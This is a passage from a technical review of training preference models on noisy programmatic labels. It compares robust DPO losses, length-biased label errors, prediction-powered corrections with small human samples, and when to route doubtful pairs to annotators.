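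The experiments added label errors in three ways. One flipped labels at random, and another made flips more likely when the two responses had similar rewards. The third added random error to each reward before comparing them, which also affects close pairs most. All three did similar harm at the same error rate. Below 30% errors, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a 45% error rate but did harm at 50%.

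Whether filtering helped depended on the type of error. Gao and colleagues dropped pairs with a small difference in reward. This made no difference against random flips, because removing close pairs leaves the error rate unchanged. Against errors on close pairs, it consistently improved the model, even though the best threshold removed more than half the data. A developer may gain less, because this filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels. Stronger regularisation, meaning a higher $\beta$ in DPO or more dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), generally didn't help and sometimes made the model worse.

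The study is also the source of the estimate, which Cao and colleagues cite, that 20% to 40% of labels are wrong. That range comes largely from rates of disagreement. For example, Google's PaLM 2 judge disagreed with people on 22% of summary pairs.

Errors can also build up over repeated rounds of preference training. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), repeated rounds of DPO on HH-RLHF without added noise raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 58.2 to 63.9. At a noise level of 0.3, the standard method scored 53.2, and merging models from different rounds raised the score to 58.9.

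#### What theory predicts

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) explain why some datasets tolerate many more flips than others. They analyse a model after a limited number of training steps, as in practice, rather than after it has fitted the data completely. In their simplified setting, examples fall into two clusters, according to which of two possible responses is better. Within each cluster, the examples' numerical representations point in roughly the same direction.

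If the clusters are tight and far apart, the model makes almost no errors on new pairs until the flip rate gets close to one half, and more data moves that limit closer to one half. If the clusters are loose, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2 (1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how tight they are. The second factor is the same as in the guarantee for robust DPO, so halving the divisor quadruples the data needed under either analysis.

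They tested this on statements about AI behaviour because HH-RLHF already contains too many errors to serve as a clean baseline. In Llama 3.1 8B, the distance between the two classes is 18.3 for statements about acausal trades (deals between agents who can't communicate) and 5.1 for statements about removing safety precautions. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the first topic, while on the second it soon began to fall almost linearly. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the classes more widely on both topics and tolerated more flips. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both topics.

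Im and Li recommend measuring this distance before training and, if the distance is small, using a robust loss such as Dr. DPO. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. Im and Li's theory covers random flips and errors on close pairs. They expect it to hold for the average flip rate when the rate varies by item, but that can only be true if the rates are unrelated to anything the model can detect in the text.

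### When the errors follow length

Programmatic labels often break that condition, and *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) shows how this can affect a robust loss. The paper compares plain DPO, Dr. DPO and its own method, GAPO, by training Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with labels flipped either at random or by response length. The length-based flips taught the model that shorter responses are better. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ordered correctly.

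| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

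Dr. DPO beat plain DPO at every rate of random label flips. When labels were flipped by length, it did worse than plain DPO at rates of 20% and above, and worse than chance at 40%. Flipping 10% of labels by length hurt plain DPO more than flipping 40% at random. The 10% result may come from an unlucky run, because accuracy was higher with 20% and 30% flipped by length, but even those accuracies were lower than with 40% flipped at random.

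A likely reason for the reversal is that a model learns a simple pattern, such as length, early in training. Labels that contradict the pattern then have a high loss, though many of them are correct. Dr. DPO gives these high-loss labels less weight, which strengthens the bias toward the pattern.

RE-PO has the same weakness. Suppose the model has learned to prefer shorter responses and gives the shorter of two responses a 90% chance of being better, while the assumed label reliability is 80%. A correct label for the longer response then gets $w = 0.31$, and a wrong label for the shorter one gets 0.97. The method would mostly reverse the correct label and leave the wrong one almost unchanged. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen with a badly misaligned starting model. They didn't see it happen in their experiments, where the injected errors were not designed to depend on a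 feature such as length.

For each batch, GAPO shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average lead of the chosen responses, then gives less weight to pairs whose lead shrinks a lot. The weights only weakly identify wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped at random, 30% of labels were wrong in the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, compared with 17% in the fifth with the highest weights. GAPO also takes about twice as long per training step, and with 40% of labels flipped according to length, it did no better than plain DPO.

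Random flips also lowered a larger model's scores. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with 20% of labels flipped. GAPO won 27.8% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, adjusted for length, against 27.4% for Dr. DPO and 25.1% for SimPO, a variant of DPO. Those rates were seven to eight points lower for GAPO and SimPO than without the flips, when GAPO won 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%.

Such experiments flip labels in data that already contains errors. If 25% of labels are wrong and a researcher flips 40% of all labels at random, $0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 45\%$ end up wrong. HH-RLHF with "0%" flips still contains natural errors, and a method that does well there may be reacting partly to them.

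### An order of work

The developer should first split the audit's trusted sample by features such as length, formatting and the rule that produced the label, to find out what kind of errors the labels contain. With 500 checked pairs, error rates of 21% where the label favours the longer response and 19% where it favours the shorter one are compatible with random errors. Rates of 30% and 5% show that the labels favour length too often. If errors are more common where annotators' votes are split, most of them are close calls.

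The next step is to remove pairs whose labels appear unreliable. Close calls are the easiest to find, because a reward model gives both responses similar scores. If errors correlate with a feature, the developer can drop pairs until the feature no longer predicts the label, but this fails when one rule based on that feature labelled every pair. For example, if every label favours the longer response, no subset can be balanced for length. Those pairs need labels from another source, and people may need to label the most doubtful ones.

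Checking about 100 of the pairs flagged by a committee or judge is worthwhile before deleting them all, because removal also discards correct labels. For random errors at rate $\varepsilon$, multiplying the number of labels by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ gives a rough estimate of how many clean labels they are worth. For example, 100,000 labels with 20% errors are worth about 36,000 clean ones. Suppose a detector flags 30,000 of them. If half of the flagged labels are wrong, removing them leaves 70,000 labels worth about 51,000 clean ones, so removal helps. If only a quarter are wrong, the remaining labels are worth about 29,000 clean ones, and keeping everything is better. In this example, removal helps only if more than about a third of the flagged labels are wrong.

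The developer should choose the loss last, after estimating $\varepsilon$ again on the remaining pairs, because cleaning changes the error rate. If the rate is below about 10% and the errors don't clearly follow any feature, plain DPO is probably good enough. If more errors remain and they look random, robust DPO and RE-PO are worth trying. If the errors still follow a feature, the developer should work on the data again, since the losses described here can't distinguish a consistent bias from a real preference.

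Any loss designed for noisy labels should be compared with plain DPO on the same data. The comparison needs trusted pairs that were not used for cleaning or tuning, and a separate score for the pairs where the suspected bias favours the wrong response. If the labels favour length, these are the pairs whose shorter response is better. A method that gains two points overall but loses ten on these pairs has made the bias worse.

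## Adding a small number of human labels

A developer with a large set of programmatic labels can often afford to add a few hundred or a few thousand human labels. These can correct a statistic calculated from the programmatic labels, replace the labels most likely to be wrong, or serve as the whole training set. Correcting a statistic requires human labels on randomly drawn pairs, while replacement works best on pairs that look doubtful.

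### Correcting an estimate

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer model A's responses to model B's. A rule labels 20,000 pairs and prefers A in 70% of them. People then check 500 random pairs. On those 500, the rule prefers A in 72% and people prefer A in 64%, so the rule overstates A's share by 8 points. Subtracting 8 from 70 gives an estimate of 62%. In general,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - f_j)$$

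where $f$ is 1 if the rule prefers A and 0 otherwise, $h$ is the same for the person, $N$ is the number of pairs with a rule label and $n$ the number that people checked. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method. Survey statisticians already knew the formula above as the difference estimator.

The estimate has no systematic error however bad the rule is, but a bad rule makes it noisier. The 95% margin of error is

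$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{h-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

With 20,000 pairs the second term hardly matters. The first grows with the number of pairs on which the rule and people disagree, and it can exceed the margin from the human votes alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight $\lambda$ on the rule's labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same weight to evaluate AI outputs with fewer annotations:

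$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - \lambda f_j)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the rule, and setting it to 1 gives the plain correction. The table shows how the margins in the example vary with how often the rule matches human labels, using the best $\lambda$ for each row.

| Rule matches people on | 500 human votes alone | Plain correction | Weighted correction | Human votes needed for the weighted margin without the rule |
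|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of pairs | ±4.2 | ±4.8 | ±4.0 | about 560 |
| 80% of pairs | ±4.2 | ±3.9 | ±3.5 | about 710 |
| 90% of pairs | ±4.2 | ±2.8 | ±2.7 | about 1,250 |

In the middle row, the best weight is 0.59, which moves the estimate from 62% to 62.8%. Unless the rule is very good, it only modestly reduces the number of human labels needed. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the human sample can shrink by roughly $R^2$, the share of the variation in human labels that the programmatic labels explain. This share is 31% in the middle row and less than 1% for a text rule that matches people on 53% of balanced pairs.

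Adding more programmatic labels soon helps very little. In an example from *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), a survey needs about 1,550 responses to detect an effect. Adding 10,000 predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.6 cuts this to about 700, and adding 100,000 cuts it to about 650.

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites two further limits. Dorner and colleagues proved that if an LLM judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, an unbiased correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Mani and colleagues showed that the weighted version can still do worse than human labels alone when there are few human labels and the programmatic labels correlate too weakly with them.

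#### When the correction fails

The checked pairs must be a random sample of all the pairs. If annotators skip the ones they find hard, the 8-point correction applies only to the easy pairs. Song, Kluger and colleagues point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) that an estimate from human labels alone would also be biased in that case.

The labeller must also be independent of the human labels that correct it. If a developer uses the 500 checked pairs to choose the rule's cut-offs, the rule will agree with people more often on those pairs than elsewhere, so the correction will be too small and the margin too narrow. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and demonstrate it on house-price data. The simplest remedy is to use a fresh sample of human labels for the correction. When human labels are too scarce for that, a method from Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered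 Inference*, can use each one for both training and correction. They train several versions of the labeller, each on part of the human labels, and correct each version with the labels it hasn't seen. This gave more precise results than setting aside some labels for training.

### Carrying the correction into training

A corrected average doesn't show which of the 20,000 labels are wrong, but the same idea works on a training loss. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, apply it to models that generate images. Their loss is

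$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(x_i, f_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell(x_j, h_j) - \ell(x_j, f_j)\big]$$

where $\ell(x, f)$ is the DPO loss on pair $x$ with the programmatic label and $\ell(x, h)$ the loss with the human one. Where the two labels agree, the bracket is zero. Where they disagree, the human label gets extra weight to make up for similar mistakes on pairs that nobody checked. If people labelled a quarter of the pairs and the model is undecided about one of them, a human label that overrules the programmatic one pushes the model seven times as hard as an ordinary label. Like robust DPO, this loss has no lower limit, so memorisation is a risk here too.

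Pham and colleagues used 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, with human labels on 1,250. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text as input, labelled the rest. The table shows PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people would like an image, for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

| Training labels | SD 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | SD 1.5, HPD | SDXL, HPD |
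|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| The same plus 3,750 from Qwen, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| The same plus 3,750 from Qwen, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.71 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

On Pick-a-Pic, Qwen agreed with people on about 83% of pairs, and the correction brought the score level with that of 5,000 human labels. On HPD, Qwen agreed with people on about 93% of pairs, so there was little to correct.

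Human raters saw a smaller benefit. Leaving out ties, they preferred the corrected model's images to the uncorrected model's 54.1% of the time (95% interval 50.4 to 57.7), and those of the model with 5,000 human labels to the corrected model's 54.0% of the time. By their judgment, the correction therefore closed perhaps half of the gap between the uncorrected model and the model with 5,000 human labels, compared with almost all of it by PickScore. The correction also helped less when the image model labelled the pairs itself after training on the same human labels. PickScore then rose only from 21.79 to 21.84, which Pham and colleagues attribute to using the same labels twice ("double-dipping").

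#### Accepting some bias

An unbiased correction has a cost when human labels are very scarce, because their random variation enters every training step. Frankel and colleagues prove that extra programmatic labels can't remove this noise. Their method, ABC-Align, therefore corrects only part of the bias. It combines three gradients, which are the directions in which different labels would move the model:

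$$\hat g = (1-a-b)\,g^{\text{prog}}_{\text{checked}} + a\,g^{\text{human}}_{\text{checked}} + b\,g^{\text{prog}}_{\text{rest}}$$

With $a = 1$ the correction is complete, and with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ the model learns from programmatic labels alone. In between, a share $1-a$ of the bias remains. If programmatic labels are plentiful, the best value is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias and $S/n$ is the noise that a complete correction would leave. If $B^2$ and $S/n$ are equal, $a^*$ is 0.5 and the expected squared error is half that of a complete correction. With four times as many human labels, $a^*$ rises to 0.8. ABC-Align adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training.

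Frankel and colleagues tested it on reward models, using a dataset of about 80,000 pairs whose own labels stood in for human ones. With trusted labels on 1% of the pairs and 20% of the others flipped at random, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for the trusted labels alone. They also tried real labellers, with trusted labels on 5% of the pairs:

| Labeller for the other pairs | Matches trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Both, uncorrected | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
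|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained model | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The labels in the last row come from an untrained model, so they should contain almost no information about quality. Frankel and colleagues say that the method falls back on the trusted labels in such cases. That would give about 66%, but ABC-Align scored 71%. Part of its lead may therefore come from something other than better use of the labels, such as steadier training steps.

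ABC-Align also did best in a DPO experiment on UltraFeedback, with 72% accuracy against 69% for the unbiased correction when 5% of labels were trusted. But the trusted labels came from GPT-4, and the errors were random flips. In a third experiment, on school mathematics, the trusted signal was an answer check. The results support using the method to combine a better source with a worse one, but they provide little evidence of how well it works when people disagree.

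### Sending doubtful pairs to people

If 80% of programmatic labels are right, four out of five random human checks merely confirm a label. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, instead direct people to the pairs most likely to be wrong. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs.
2. The developer sorts the pairs by how far the chosen response leads. Pairs with a large lead probably have correct labels. At the other end are pairs where the reward model prefers the rejected response, despite having trained on the opposite label.
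3. The developer flips the labels at the extreme end without asking anyone, and people label the pairs next to them.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels with large leads. The pairs in between stay out.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for several rounds, usually on a random quarter of the dataset. The last reward model then relabels the whole dataset.

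Xu and colleagues report that this matches full human annotation with 6% of the human labels on HH-RLHF and 7% on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. That is still about 9,700 and 6,500 labels, respectively. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%, and to 91.8% after the last step. A model trained with DPO on the resulting data beat the model it started from in 58.1% of comparisons judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 55.7% for full "human" labels and 49.2% for GPT-4o's.

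Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for these experiments. They trained a reward model on the original labels and flipped every label that contradicted its ranking, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, so the "human" labels they used all matched the reward model's ranking. This explains how accuracy could reach 91.8% on a dataset where two people agree on about 63% of pairs. The experiments show that one reward model can learn another's ranking from 6% to 7% of its labels. Real annotators would be less consistent, particularly on the doubtful pairs, and repeating their labels four times would also repeat their mistakes.

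The comparison with random selection is also flawed. On HH-RLHF, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as a baseline in which people labelled random pairs. But RLTHF also repeats the human labels and drops doubtful pairs, while the baseline only added the human labels to GPT-4o's. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of RLTHF raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% with those two steps, but only to 75.8% without them. Nobody tested random pairs with both steps, so the benefit of choosing which pairs people label is unknown.

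#### Which pairs gain most from a person

An annotator adds the most accuracy on pairs where a person is much more accurate than the existing label, and these aren't always the pairs where that label is most likely to be wrong. Suppose a programmatic label is right 50% of the time on a close call and a person is right 55% of the time. Using the person's label adds 5 points of accuracy. If another programmatic label is right 60% of the time but a person who checks the facts is right 95% of the time, the person's label adds 35 points. Frankel and colleagues mention *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) as an example of routing, in which a system decides whether a person or a language model should label each pair. A developer can approximate this by using the audit sample to compute the accuracy of programmatic and human labels for each prompt topic, then sending annotators pairs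 from the topics with the largest gap.

Like confident learning, RLTHF can't find the errors that a length rule makes, because its reward model learns them. Before the first round, Xu and colleagues have people check a few pairs in which one response scores far above the other. This check could reveal the problem, but it wouldn't locate the errors in the pairs they didn't check.

### Training on the clean labels alone

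A more basic objection is that a developer who has some clean labels may not need the programmatic ones. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) made this objection to weak supervision in general in *Weaker Than You Think*. They noticed that published methods used clean labels to choose training settings and decide when to stop training. Without clean labels for this purpose, none of the methods they tested did much better than the weak labels. When they trained a model directly on the clean labels, about 10 examples per class were enough to outperform the weak-supervision methods on most of eight datasets, which covered tasks such as sorting news by topic and finding names in text. The hardest dataset required 400 clean sentences, 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled ones.

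They also found that training on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones did about as well as more elaborate ways of combining the two. But with 50 clean examples per class, the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

In this second stage, clean labels helped most when they contradicted the weak ones. Results were best when around 50% of the clean labels matched the weak ones, and fell sharply when more than 70% did. If 800 of 1,000 human labels match the programmatic ones, a developer could try finishing training on the 200 that don't match and 200 of those that do.

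Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the older datasets were too easy. They introduced BoxWRENCH, a benchmark with more classes, rarer classes and specialist subjects. They then looked for the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which weak labels stop helping. The crossover was below 200 labels on four of six older datasets, but above 1,000 for bank customers' questions in 77 classes and product reviews in 31 classes. Better rules also raised the crossover. On a dataset of chemical relations, improving the rules' accuracy from 55% to 63% moved the crossover by F1 score from about 800 labels to 1,600.

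The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Ten examples per class for 77 classes is 770 labels, not far from BoxWRENCH's 1,000. Both papers also tested relatively small BERT-family models on classification, not on preferences.

Preference pairs have only two classes, which supports the objection, but the human labels are much noisier. By the $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule for random errors, 1,000 single votes, each right about 77% of the time, are equivalent to about 300 clean labels. By the same rule, 20,000 programmatic labels are equivalent to 7,200 clean labels if they are 80% accurate, 800 if they are 60% accurate and 72 if they are 53% accurate. Systematic errors make the programmatic labels less useful still. The result for text rules on HH-RLHF fits this pattern, since labels from those rules gave no gain once about 7,200 human labels were available.

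### Choosing by budget and type of error

The sizes in this table are rough, because few experiments have varied the budget and the type of error together.

| Human labels available | Errors look random or fall on close pairs | Errors follow a feature such as length | Labels barely beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 500 | Correct the estimate, train on the programmatic labels | Correct the estimate, then change the rule | Collect more human labels |
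| About 500 to 5,000 | Partial correction in training, as in ABC-Align | Complete correction in training, as in debiased DPO | Train on the human labels alone |
| More than 5,000 | Send doubtful pairs to people | Send people pairs where the feature decided the label | Train on the human labels alone |

A partial correction is a poor choice when errors correlate with a feature, because it leaves some of the bias in place by design. In the middle row, the developer should also try training on the programmatic labels and then on the human ones, which is easier to set up than either correction.

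Pairs chosen for being doubtful give a biased estimate unless every pair had a known, non-zero chance of selection and the developer weights each result by one over that chance. Splitting the human labels into two sets is usually simpler. For example, a developer with 6,000 labels could first have people label 500 random pairs and use those only to test the finished model. The other 5,500 labels can go wherever they are most useful.
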